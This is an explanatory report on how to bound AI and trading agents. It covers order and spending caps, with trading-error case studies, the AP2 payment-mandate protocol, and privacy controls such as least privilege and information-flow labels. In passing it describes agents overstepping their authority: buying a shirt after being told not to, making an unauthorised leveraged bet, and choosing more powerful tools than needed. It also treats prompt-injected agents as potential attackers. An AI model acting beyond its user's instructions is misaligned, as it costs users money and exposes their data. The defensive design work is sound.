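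When software enforces a total, the worst loss is about that total multiplied by the loss per unit, however long detection takes. But a daily total has to be large enough for a busy day, so a fault that starts in the first minute could use nearly all of it. If the invented agent has a daily total of 100,000 shares and sends 30 orders of 1,000 shares a minute, it reaches the total in 3 minutes and 20 seconds. A further limit of 5,000 shares a minute would stretch that to 20 minutes, which might give someone time to step in. Without a cap per order, a single mistyped order could also use up the day's total in one stock and block all the legitimate orders that followed.

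Citigroup's London firm had a runaway of this kind in May 2021. Its software generated about 600 orders a second for one stock, and 1,066,493 in total before staff stopped it. The exchange noticed before the bank did. Months earlier, staff had switched off a redundant check, and a bug had disabled the duplicate-order, volume and price checks along with it. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the bank's monitoring missed the problem because the disabled control no longer sent notifications. A separate count of orders per minute would probably have caught the runaway within seconds.

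A year later, the same firm had caps on individual orders but no hard limit on their total. On 2 May 2022, a trader there meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth more than $7,000, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) traces a basket of 349 orders through a bank's systems. The order system had a hard limit of $2 billion per stock, which was above the average order of about $1.3 billion. Across the basket, that limit allowed a total of $698 billion. The only limit on the whole basket was a soft one of $100 million.

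| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard limits on single stocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected for missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended by automatic controls during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trader received 711 warnings in a single pop-up, which showed only 18 lines at a time. Of the warnings, 65 were for hard limits. The warning about the basket's total was at the bottom, and it gave no figure because a data feed was down. The trader overrode all the soft limits without scrolling through the list. A final confirmation then showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

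The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the error and cancelled the orders, about 14 minutes after placing them. It lost $48 million, or 3.4 cents for each dollar sold. The loss would probably have been much worse if the trading algorithm had not been spreading the sales over the day, at about $100 million a minute. This gave staff time to intervene, but the people assigned to watch did not. One desk, covering for absent colleagues, did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. Another team's software filtered out all but eight of the alerts it received, and the team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

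Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard limit on the total value of a basket since 2013. By the time of the incident it was $4 billion, which would have blocked the whole basket. Within two weeks, the London desk had the same limit and had lowered its cap per stock to $250 million. The limit on the total still matters with the tighter cap, because 349 orders of $250 million add up to $87 billion. But $4 billion is about 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so the limit on the total wouldn't stop someone who typed one extra zero and entered $580 million.

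### Why a cap should scale with normal volume

From late 2012 to mid-2014, erroneous orders from Merrill Lynch disrupted the market at least 15 times. Merrill had caps on order size, but the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) found them too high to be effective. One cap allowed 5 million shares per order in a stock that traded only about 79,000 shares a day, so the software would not block an order unless it exceeded 63 days of normal trading. Two companies' share prices fell by 99 per cent during the disruptions, and prices recovered within seconds.

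A large order can do this because it uses up the available buyers. Shares sell first to whoever offers the best price, then at lower and lower offers. If the order is small compared with normal trading, the first few offers may be enough to fill it. If it is several times the day's volume, the last shares may sell for almost nothing. The loss per share in the formula therefore depends on the size of the order. If that loss rose in direct proportion to order size, doubling the cap would quadruple the worst loss on a single order.

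A cap of 5 per cent of average daily volume would allow an order of 3,950 shares in Merrill's thinly traded stock and 2.5 million in a stock that trades 50 million shares a day. At $100 a share, the larger order would be worth $250 million, and an error on an order that size might lose more than the firm can afford. A sensible design also has a dollar cap and applies whichever of the two caps is lower.

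Merrill had set limits as high as 25 million shares for some trading strategies, and it cut them to 50,000 after the investigation began. The cut suggests that Merrill had no legitimate need for much of the original limits. Citigroup already had a hard limit of 95 per cent of average daily volume on orders that bypassed its algorithms. The FCA concluded that applying the same limit to the May 2022 basket would have cancelled every order in it. That limit is still loose, because it allows a single order to be nearly as large as an average day's trading.

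A cap scaled to trading volume depends on market data, which can be missing. During the Citigroup incident, the software could not find the index price and used −1 instead. The screen valued the basket at −58,000,000, and the trader, who expected 58 million, carried on. A volume-based cap should block the order when it has no volume figure, or use another source. In its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, recommends having substitute data ready, such as the previous day's closing price. It also advises brokers to consider how long the supply of buyers and sellers takes to recover after a large trade, which is a good reason to limit volume over several minutes as well as in each order.

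### Legitimate orders or bearable losses

A firm can base a cap on the orders it wants to allow or on the loss it can survive. Suppose the invented agent placed 20,000 legitimate orders last quarter, 99.9 per cent of them for 2,000 shares or fewer, and the largest for 6,000. A cap of 2,000 shares would have blocked 20 orders, few enough for a person to review. But if the agent placed 30 orders a minute and lost 50 cents a share, it could still lose up to $300,000 in the ten minutes before anyone noticed.

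If the firm can bear a loss of only $50,000, the formula gives a cap of about 333 shares. That might block a lot of real business. For example, if 1,800 of last quarter's orders were larger than the cap, it would have stopped 9 per cent of all orders that quarter.

The firm can often resolve this conflict by changing another term. If it keeps the 2,000-share cap but allows only five orders a minute, the worst loss falls to $50,000. The agent averages less than one order a minute, so this limit would rarely affect it except in bursts. Enforcing a limit of 100,000 shares a day would also hold the loss to about $50,000, however fast the agent trades.

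The largest loss a firm can bear is best treated as an upper limit on the cap, and how far below that limit to set it should depend on the firm's record of legitimate orders. A wealthy firm might survive an erroneous order for 20,000 shares, but if its agent never legitimately needs more than 6,000, a higher cap only lets mistakes through. US regulators expect brokers to consider both. The market access rule requires capital thresholds, and FINRA criticises firms whose limits do not suit their business model or whose records do not show why the limits are reasonable.

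Past orders are a weaker guide when an agent is new or its task has changed. They may also miss rare but legitimate events, such as an annual rebalancing of a fund, and may contain undetected errors. A firm can give a new agent a low cap based on the bearable loss and raise it as evidence accumulates. However, the bearable loss counts only the firm's own money. Knight's trades helped move the prices of 75 stocks by more than 5 per cent, and some other investors got worse prices as a result. A firm may therefore need a tighter cap than its own finances require, to protect others.

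### Raising a cap for a real order

Tight caps block legitimate large orders, and blocking an order can lose money. In May 2018 a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move a holding from another bank. An exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff saw only the rejected purchase, split it into two smaller orders and got one of them, for 2 million shares, into the closing auction without the matching sale. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The exchange's cap had worked as designed, but Citigroup's monitoring system didn't show staff that the two orders were linked.

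The usual remedy is to raise the cap temporarily. FINRA recommends that brokers have a process for requesting, approving, reviewing and documenting such increases, and for restoring the original limits afterwards. It found that some brokers did not require approval, record a justification or make sure that the old limit was restored. The EU standards are stricter. A firm may submit a blocked order only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after its risk managers have verified the order and a designated person has authorised it.

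Staff at Citigroup changed limits without such a process. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, they loosened a control that suspended trading in a stock after its price moved by a set percentage, raising the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent. That may well have been reasonable at the time, but nobody reviewed it for the next two years, and it was still at 15 per cent on the day of the $444 billion error. The FCA found that at 5 per cent the control would have suspended more orders. In a separate system for quoting prices, traders made about 985 changes to the maximum size between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority. Only 31 were increases, but the traders did not know they needed approval.

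A firm should raise the cap only for the order that needs it. Suppose the invented agent has to place its occasional order for 6,000 shares. If the firm raises the general cap to 6,000 for the afternoon, a malfunction at five orders a minute could cost $150,000 in ten minutes. If it instead permits one order of 6,000 shares in one named stock, and software withdraws the permission after the agent uses it, an error in that order would cost about $3,000 at the same loss per share. The person who approves the exception needs to see the order's full size in dollars and as a share of daily volume, because approving it without checking gives no more protection than a soft limit.

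### AI agents that trade

In 2026, several US brokers began letting ordinary customers connect AI agents to their accounts. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) lists launches at Public in March, Robinhood in May, and Coinbase and SoFi in June. Robinhood has about 27 million customers with money in their accounts, according to Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* (2026).

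Robinhood (2026) relies mainly on a cap on the total money available to the agent. The customer opens a separate account, and the agent can trade only with the money in it. Robinhood notifies the customer of each trade, and the customer can disconnect the agent at any time. Coinbase also lets users cap the size of each trade and choose which assets the agent may trade, according to Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026).

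A separate account works well as a limit when the agent can only buy shares with the customer's own money, because the customer can't lose more than that money. At first, Robinhood's agents could do only that, according to the company's *Trading with your agent*. The limit is less secure with options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price. Robinhood's later product page, *Put institutional power to work*, warns that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment.

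An account's balance can also grow. On 22 February 2026, a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency and instead sent everything it held, which it said was worth about $250,000. Finder reports that the bot's developer had given it $50,000 a few days earlier and instructed it to "make no mistakes". The only apparent limit on the transfer was the balance, which had grown to five times the original sum. A cap on each transfer would have stopped the error.

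For a private customer, the time to detection may be hours, because the customer may be asleep when a notification arrives. Pausing an agent prevents new instructions but does not cancel orders the broker has already received, according to Robinhood's customer agreement. The kill function in the EU standards, by contrast, must cancel orders still waiting to trade. Robinhood now requires customers to approve each trade by default, which should prevent many unwanted orders if customers read what they approve. But it states that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents, and that customers bear the risk.

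Regulators have not published specific caps for AI agents. In December 2025, FINRA warned that agents might act without human approval or beyond their authority, and suggested that firms consider how to restrict the agents' actions and where to involve a person. It also said its existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. It then asked brokers how they were using agents (InvestmentNews, *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*, January 2026). Its next annual report, in December 2026, again called for tighter controls on AI (Almazora, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, 2026).

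The market access rule covers customers who trade through a broker's connection to an exchange, so an agent's orders should face the same checks as a person's. But those checks mainly protect the broker and the market. A mistaken $5,000 purchase could empty a customer's account and still be far below a limit designed to catch errors of millions of dollars.

In June 2026, seven members of Congress asked the SEC whether it had required or recommended limits on these agents' funding, positions and order size (Foster and Sherman, 2026). Their letter also raised the possibility that agents trained on similar data would make the same trades at once. Caps on single orders would not prevent that, just as they did not prevent it among the simulated purchasing agents. A broker could limit the total that its customers' agents trade in one stock, but that limit would not cover agents at other brokers.

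## How do spending limits bind an agent that buys things?

A broker can enforce a cap on trades because every order passes through its systems. When an agent buys something, the payment involves several companies, including the agent's provider, the shop, the shop's payment processor and the bank that issued the card. A user may tell the agent to spend no more than $150, but unless that limit reaches a company that can stop the payment, it holds only if the model follows the instruction.

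### Why card payments assume a person

On an ordinary shopping site, clicking "buy" counts as the buyer's decision. The shop and the bank may check that the person clicking is the cardholder, but they don't have to check whether the cardholder wants the goods. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, which describes a standard Google announced in September 2025, lists three questions that are left open when an agent clicks instead. They are whether the user authorized the agent to make this particular purchase, whether the request matches what the user wanted or the agent misread it or invented a product detail, and who is accountable if the purchase is wrong.

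The answers determine who loses money. If a US cardholder disputes a charge, the bank that issued the card generally refunds them first. According to *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the bank can then pass the loss to the shop unless the shop has enough evidence that the cardholder authorised the payment. That evidence is harder to produce when an agent made the purchase.

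US law tends to put the loss on the consumer when an agent makes a mistaken electronic transfer from the consumer's bank account. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that Regulation E presumes a transfer is authorised if the consumer gave the agent payment credentials, even if the agent then did something the consumer never intended. The same mistake might therefore cost the shop money if the agent paid by credit card, but cost the consumer money if it paid from a bank account.

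### Open and closed mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) replaces the click with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. The signature lets each company confirm who approved a mandate and detect any later change to it. Version 0.2 came out in April 2026, and Google has since given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys.

The agent shows the shop a checkout mandate, which covers the goods. It shows a payment mandate, which covers the money, to the credential provider (the wallet or other service that holds the user's card details). The payment mandate may also go to the card network and the shop's payment processor.

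Either kind of mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase the agent has not yet found, such as one pair of a certain shoe for at most $200. A closed mandate authorises one specific basket at one price. If the user is present, they can look at the basket and sign the closed mandates directly. If they will be away, they sign open mandates in advance. The agent later signs the closed ones and sends both, so that each company can check the purchase against the user's conditions.

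Keeping goods and money in separate mandates also helps the user get a fair price. A shop that knew a buyer would pay up to $1,000 would have little reason to charge $900. Under AP2, the agent shows each company only the conditions it needs to check, so a shop can verify the items without learning the maximum. A shop that processes its own payments might still see the maximum.

The agent drafts the mandates, but the user approves them on a screen that ordinary code controls, with no language model involved. AP2's technical specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, calls this screen a trusted surface. The companies' checks must also run in ordinary code, even if a company uses an AI agent for the rest of its business. The protocol's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker.

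### What a user can sign

Version 0.2 defines ten constraints for open mandates.

| Constraint | What the check compares | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants | The shop against a list | Shop |
| Line items | Each item and quantity against the acceptable ones | Shop |
| Amount range | The price against a maximum and an optional minimum | Credential provider; network if involved |
| Budget | This payment plus earlier ones against a total | Same |
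| Recurrence | The time since the last payment, and the number of payments | Same |
| Payees | The recipient of the money against a list | Same |
| Instruments | The card or account against a list | Same |
| Execution date | The payment date against a permitted period | Same |
| Initiation services | The firm that starts a bank payment against a list | Same |
| Reference | The payment against the checkout mandate it belongs to | Same |

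The payment processor has to confirm that the payment credential was issued for this checkout, so a thief can't use one issued for shoes to buy a television.

The line-item check is strict. In the documentation's example, the user wants one pair of shoes, either red or blue, and one pair of socks. A basket with red shoes and socks passes, but one with both pairs of shoes fails, as does one with shoes but no socks.

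The budget is a running total, which the earlier examples of split refunds and simulated purchasing agents showed to be necessary, but it counts only payments made under one mandate. A user who signs three mandates with a budget of $500 each has authorised $1,500, and no company in the chain is required to add up the budgets. AP2 recommends that the agent's provider give users a way to see and manage their active mandates, which would let users work out the total themselves.

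Units could also cause errors. The amount range is in whole cents, so a $1,000 maximum is 100000. The budget has no stated unit, but its example of 1000.00 looks like dollars. A developer who copied 100000 from the amount range to the budget could therefore authorise $100,000. The documentation's example of an amount range also has a maximum of 100.50, which is not a whole number of cents. The units are worth testing before launch, because Citigroup's $444 billion basket began with a number in the wrong field.

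### Buying concert tickets while the user is away

One of AP2's examples is a user who asks an agent to buy two tickets to a concert as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. With illustrative prices added, the purchase goes as follows:

1. The agent repeats the request back to the user and drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate.
2. The trusted surface displays the conditions, and the user approves them with a fingerprint or similar check. The signed mandates name the agent's cryptographic key, so no other agent can use them. They should also expire as soon as the task allows. The user then leaves.
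3. Tickets go on sale. The agent puts two in a basket at $460 each, and the seller returns a signed checkout for $920.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that checkout. Each contains a hash, a short code computed from the checkout's contents, which would no longer match if anyone changed the basket.
5. The credential provider verifies the signatures, compares $920 with the $1,000 maximum and checks any other payment conditions. If everything passes, it issues a payment token.
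6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the seller, which checks the items and starts the payment.
7. The payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout. The seller and the processor then issue signed receipts.

If the two tickets cost $485 each and the booking fee is $45, the total is $1,015 and the credential provider refuses. The agent can look for cheaper seats and try again once it has a receipt for the refusal.

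The wait for a receipt prevents double spending. Without it, an agent could use the same mandate to buy two pairs of tickets from two sellers, each for less than $1,000. But the specification makes the agent's software mainly responsible for waiting, and AP2 advises developers to keep that software separate from the language model. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject overlapping purchases but don't have to. This is a weak point in a protocol that treats the agent as an attacker, and a cautious credential provider would reject the second purchase anyway.

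None of the ten constraints covers "close to the main stage". The user could list acceptable tickets by product code, but the seller may not publish those codes before the sale begins. Without that list, a pair of seats at the back for $920 could pass every check.

If the seller is unsure whether it can meet the request, for example because the user did not name a specific product, it can refuse to complete the sale until the user confirms. It returns an "unresolved constraint" error, and the user then approves the actual basket, as in a purchase with the user present. The credential provider can also require the user to confirm.

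However, calling the user back is optional for the seller, which would often prefer to make the sale. The agent's provider could make this step harder to skip by defining a new constraint for the seating area. Any company that doesn't recognise a constraint must treat it as failed, so a seller with no code for seating areas could not ignore the condition. The drawback is that the concert may sell out while the user is asleep. A user who would rather have bad seats than none would be better off leaving the condition out.

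### Approving every purchase

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026. It requires a security check for every purchase, so the agent has no open-ended authority to spend, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). In AP2's terms, the user is always present. If the item description shows where the seats are, the user could notice that they are at the back, which a $1,000 cap would not catch. But the agent could not buy tickets at midnight without waking the user, and the check works only if the user reads the screen.

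In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026), a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of Integria AI, dismisses an agent that needs approval for each purchase as "a faster checkout button, not an agent". This somewhat undersells such an agent, since finding the right product is often most of the work of buying it. Still, OpenAI itself expects to move to advance approval within limits.

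Visa announced a design closer to that in June 2026, when it connected its payment network to ChatGPT. Axios reported that users would be able to set approval requirements as well as caps and merchant restrictions, but neither company knew yet what this would look like on screen. *Visa thinks it’s a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) describes an example from Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, in which a customer asks for wireless headphones under $150 and ChatGPT finds and buys a pair.

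Forestell expected people to approve most purchases at first. After perhaps a thousand approvals, he suggested, the agent might ask, "Do you want me to just not check?" The question may be reasonable, but letting the agent ask it is risky because a hijacked agent could ask it too. In any design, the agent must have no access to the channel for raising a limit. AP2 applies the same principle to signatures. When the agent's provider signs mandates for the user, the agent must not be able to use the provider's signing key without going through the trusted surface.

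### Alerts and limits

On 30 April 2026, Cloudflare, which hosts websites and sells internet services, began letting agents open accounts, register domain names and publish software through a system it built with Stripe. A person must accept Cloudflare's terms, but the agent can do the rest. Cloudflare (2026) acknowledges the worry that an agent might buy dozens of domains. By default, Stripe limits spending to $100 a month for any one provider.

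This default protects people who never open the settings page. But because it applies to each provider separately, an agent that used ten providers could spend $1,000 a month without exceeding it.

Cloudflare suggests that users who raise the limit set budget alerts. An alert is a weaker control because it notifies the user of spending without stopping it. Suppose an agent gets stuck in a loop that costs $40 an hour and passes its $100 alert at 11 p.m. If the user doesn't read the email until 7 a.m., the agent will have spent another $320, which a $100 limit would have blocked.

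The same difference matters for the model provider's bill, since developers often pay for each request. A spending alert leaves the agent running, while a limit that rejects further requests stops it and can interrupt legitimate work, such as answering customers on a busy day. Setting an alert well below the limit is sensible because it gives someone time to decide whether to raise the limit.

PayBox, a wallet from the cryptocurrency payments company MoonPay, works with Claude and ChatGPT and combines several spending controls. Users put money into it first, which limits the possible loss to roughly the balance. They can also restrict it to purchases under $100 or require it to notify them before any purchase, according to Fortune's *MoonPay launches universal AI shopping wallet for non-technical Claude and ChatGPT consumers* (2026). Notice before a purchase is more useful than notice afterwards,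 but it limits spending only if the wallet waits for the user's answer.

### How much, but not what for

The main objection to these limits is that they control how much an agent spends but not what it buys. Wagman imagines a user who asks an agent to plan a family holiday for $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The user authorised every payment and every company delivered what the agent ordered, but the family didn't get the holiday they wanted.

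AP2's constraints would probably not have prevented this. The execution date controls when the payment happens, not when the family flies. A line-item constraint could specify the exact flights and hotel, but then the user would already have done most of the planning.

Some of the three mistakes are easier to prevent than others, though. Software could check that the travel dates fall on a permitted weekend, that the fare includes bags and, if the user had given a maximum distance, that the hotel is close enough to the beach. The difficulty is thinking of these conditions in advance. Many people would mention the dates, but fewer would think to write "no more than ten minutes' walk from the sea" until they had stayed in a hotel that was too far away.

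A limit can also fail when the instruction is clear. Aashis Luitel, who teaches AI at the University of the Cumberlands, gives an example in Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money. Can anyone prove you authorised it?* (2026). A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. A $30 cap would not have prevented this, because the task required a cap of zero.

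When the user disputes the charge, the shop can show an order from the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task. The user may have given the agent access to the shopping account weeks earlier, and that access still permits purchases. The shop fills the order because the access is valid and it doesn't receive the instruction not to buy, which only the agent's provider has.

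### Recording what the user wants

Wagman's first remedy is a mandate that records the user's purpose as well as a price limit. It would include the user's priorities, acceptable trade-offs and when the agent must ask first, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". The shop, the payment provider and anyone judging a later dispute could check the relevant parts without seeing all the user's private instructions.

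Escalation conditions look like the most practical part of this proposal. "Non-refundable" is a category trigger, and shops already know which fares are refundable, but they would have to use a standard label for code to apply the rule reliably. In the sample checkout in AP2's documentation, the return policy field contains the words "30-day returns", and another shop might word the same policy differently.

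Preferences are harder to enforce. If a user writes that a good location matters more than a low price, no simple comparison can decide whether a hotel that is $300 cheaper and 15 minutes further away is acceptable. A second AI system could judge this, but it would make some mistakes. A written preference would still be useful in a dispute, because it would show what the agent had been told.

In the shirt example, Luitel proposes evidence tied to the task. The agent's provider would turn the request into limits that other companies can enforce: search for 15 minutes, buy nothing and don't pass any purchasing authority to another agent. The user would approve these limits before the agent started. A signed record would link the user's account, the agent and the task, and each company would store the same task reference in records that reveal any later alteration. At checkout, the shop would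 check the purchase against the signed limits and refuse it.

This would have stopped the shirt order if the shop had insisted on seeing the record. If a shop accepts any order from a logged-in account, the agent can buy the shirt without showing a mandate. The method would help less with the holiday, where nobody had stated the conditions. It also relies on the user to notice if the agent's provider mistranslates the request, though the user could still check the original wording.

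AP2 already supplies part of this evidence. Its mandates and receipts can show what the user approved and what each company saw. But the specification does not cover how long companies must keep the records, how to retrieve them or how to resolve a dispute. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also working on agent identity and permission. In a draft paper from February 2026, it proposed to begin with agents inside organisations and perhaps address public-facing and individual agents later. Luitel points out in Stuff that this postpones the harder case, in which a consumer's agent deals with several unrelated companies.

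### Who pays when the agent is wrong

Better evidence can show what happened without settling who bears the loss. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an agent that is supposed to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars but loses it on an unauthorised bet with borrowed money. A group of researchers argues that nobody currently has to repay the user.

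Cardholders can dispute some failures, such as defective goods, and Constantin reports that ChatGPT Wallet preserves those protections. According to Ortutay and Sweet, Forestell said Visa would keep asking whether the consumer meant to make the purchase and whether the shop processed it properly. He acknowledged that the outcome might change if both had done their part but "something happened in the middle". The $5,000 holiday fits that description. Visa is changing the data it collects with each payment to prevent such problems, but Forestell did not say who would pay for one.

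Wagman wants rules that settle this in advance, perhaps by placing the loss on whichever party could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Card companies did something similar when they made the party that had not adopted chip technology bear certain counterfeit-fraud losses, which gave shops and banks a strong reason to upgrade. A comparable rule for agents might make a shop pay for the shirt if it ignored a signed instruction not to buy, and make the agent's provider pay if it never passed the instruction on. The holiday case would still be hard to settle, because the provider could say the request was vague and the user could say any sensible travel agent would have asked about the dates.

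Wagman also proposes a duty of loyalty, because an agent's provider may earn money from the shops. OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now, but Instant Checkout, an earlier service it retired in March 2026, charged merchants 4 per cent of each sale. At that rate, the provider would earn $200 from a $5,000 holiday and $120 from a $3,000 one. A spending cap would reduce this conflict of interest but not remove it.

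### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, in the US Senate on 21 July 2026. Warner (2026) argued in a summary of an earlier draft that an agent with access to a user's credit cards and email must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", or roughly, put the user's interests first. The bill would require agents to follow users' instructions and expectations, avoid self-dealing and keep auditable records in real time. Users could not waive these protections. Providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, and NIST would identify or develop standards for proving what a user had delegated.

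The bill would also require the platforms it covers to admit authorised agents on the same terms as users, though platforms could still impose security conditions and block malicious agents. This requirement could matter as much to shoppers as the duties on agents, because a valid mandate is useless at a shop that blocks every agent. United Airlines, for instance, said in November 2026 that it would stop agents from booking tickets.

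Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reported that the bill was pending before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The firm also noted that the bill does not settle when an agent's purchase legally binds the user, or how users, sellers, platforms and providers should share the loss when a properly identified agent exceeds its authority. If the bill became law, the FTC could penalise a provider whose agent ignored an instruction not to buy a $30 shirt, but the shop and the user could still dispute who should bear the loss.

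## How can a privacy boundary be written so that software can enforce it?

A privacy boundary is a rule on which data an agent may read and who it may share that data with. It is harder to write than a spending cap because every payment request contains an amount, whereas an email has no field for how private its contents are or who may see them. The boundary also has to stop the agent from reading data its task does not require, and from giving someone data they should not have, even if the agent had good reason to read it.

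Suppose a user, Nora, asks an agent to book a dermatology appointment about a mole. The agent needs her free hours, her insurance number and the reason for the visit. If it also opens letters from her therapist, it has read too much, even if nothing leaves her account. Narrower permissions would prevent that, but they would not stop the agent from telling her manager about the mole, because it needs that information to give to the clinic.

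### Reading more than the task needs

The usual remedy for excessive access is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out this principle in the 1970s. *SkillScope* (2026) applies it one task at a time, because the same action can be legitimate for one task and excessive for another. Nora's agent should be able to look up her insurance number when it books a doctor, but not when it buys shoes.

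Most online services grant access by scope, a named permission such as "read calendar" or "send mail". *Beyond OAuth* (2026), a critique of the standard behind most of these permissions, points out that a scope covers a type of operation, while a task needs that operation only on particular things. For Nora's task, the agent needs to read two weeks of her calendar and write to one clinic, but the nearest scopes might let it read her whole calendar and write to anyone. If she grants a standing authorisation, which lasts until she withdraws it, the agent will still have that access next month when it compares shoe prices on shop pages written by strangers.

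Google publishes tables of the scopes, or access permissions, that each function in 517 of its programming interfaces will accept. Any one of the scopes listed for a function is enough to use it, and Google leaves the choice to the developer, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026). Many developers grant more access than is needed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1 per cent of their permissions, and another in which 99.8 per cent of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub had more access than they needed. Agents can't be relied on to limit their own access either. Across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary over 30 per cent of the time.

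Short-lived credentials reduce the excess. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a token that ties a task to a user, an agent and a permitted purpose. The agent's software exchanges this token for narrower credentials that expire soon afterwards and each cover one resource and action. Nora's agent might get ten minutes of access to her free hours. However, a token already issued to another service may remain valid after the task ends. *CreepScope* (2026) assesses a permission's timing separately from its breadth, because a permission exactly as broad as the task requires can still start too early or end too late.

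Narrow credentials do not help much if the agent has chosen an intrusive plan. To find Nora's insurance number, it could search her whole mailbox or ask her. The search requires mailbox access, so a tool that trims unnecessary permissions would leave that access in place. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, propose comparing plans before granting permissions. If A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π needs and G is the set already granted, the agent should look for a plan that does the job well enough and satisfies A(π) ⊆ G. It should ask for more permissions only if it finds no such plan.

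The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a similar principle, data minimisation, which limits personal data to what is necessary for the stated purpose. The regulation does not cover purely personal activity, so Nora herself is probably exempt, but a company that processes her data through an agent generally is not. Minimisation applies to what a tool returns as well as to which tools the agent can use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends limiting how much output reaches the model and redacting sensitive fields. A calendar tool could return "free on Tuesday from 2 p.m." and leave out the titles of Nora's other appointments. Minimisation also applies to the audit log, which can become a second copy of everything private the agent has read. OpenAI advises keeping references and records of decisions, and redacting sensitive content.

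### Judging where data may go

Zhou and Zhang give an example of a correct rule that is lost before it reaches the software that enforces it. A user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the written policy records both the content and the recipient. The system then issues a credential that grants only permission to send mail. The mail server finds the credential valid and would deliver the summary to Bob as well. Either the server must receive the full rule, or another check must apply it before the request reaches the server.

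A privacy rule needs a theory of which disclosures are wrong. The most widely used is contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004. It treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information rather than as secrecy. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may properly share with a physician but would not expect to reach a bank's loan officer. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) lists the five features that define a flow: the sender, recipient, subject (the person the information is about), type of information and terms on which the sender passes it on.

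Nora's booking could involve the following four flows. The sender in each is her agent.

| Recipient | Subject | Information | Terms | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Nora | Insurance number, reason for visit | In confidence, for her care | Allow |
| Manager | Nora | Away on Tuesday, 2 to 4 p.m. | To arrange cover | Allow |
| Manager | Nora | Reason for visit | To explain the absence | Refuse |
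| Clinic | Nora's sister | Chemotherapy on Thursday | To explain why Nora can't come on Thursday | Refuse |

A filter that blocked every mention of a medical condition would stop the agent from booking the appointment. A list of approved contacts would not help, because the clinic and the manager would both be on it. A rule that health information may go to clinics would let the agent tell the clinic about the chemotherapy, which Nora's sister told her about in confidence. The clinic needs to know only that Thursday won't work.

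Code can enforce these decisions if each piece of information has a list of the people who may receive it, which Staab and colleagues call an allow-set. The reason for the visit would have the set {Nora, clinic}, and the sister's treatment would have {Nora, sister}. The software can then block any other recipient without interpreting the medical details. However, someone has to write the sets, and the sets don't include the terms on which information is shared. If the clinic later used Nora's details for marketing, no check on her side could detect it.

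### Labels that travel with the data

An agent rarely forwards a document unchanged. It summarises, combines and rewrites, so a check that only recognises the original would miss most leaks. Information-flow control, a technique much older than language models, deals with this in three steps:

1. **Label the data at the source.** When a tool returns an email or a calendar entry, code attaches the set of permitted readers. For an email, these could be its sender and recipients.
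2. **Carry the label through each computation.** If the software combines two items, only people permitted to read both may read the result. Data open to {A, B, C} and data open to {B, C, D} produce a text open to {B, C}.
3. **Check the label at the exit.** Before a tool call sends anything, code confirms that every recipient is in the set of permitted readers. One outsider on a group email is enough to block it.

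A second label can mark data as untrusted if an outsider could have written it. Any result derived even partly from untrusted data is also labelled untrusted, and a rule can forbid the agent from taking consequential actions based on untrusted text. This protects against prompt injection without anyone having to recognise the injected text.

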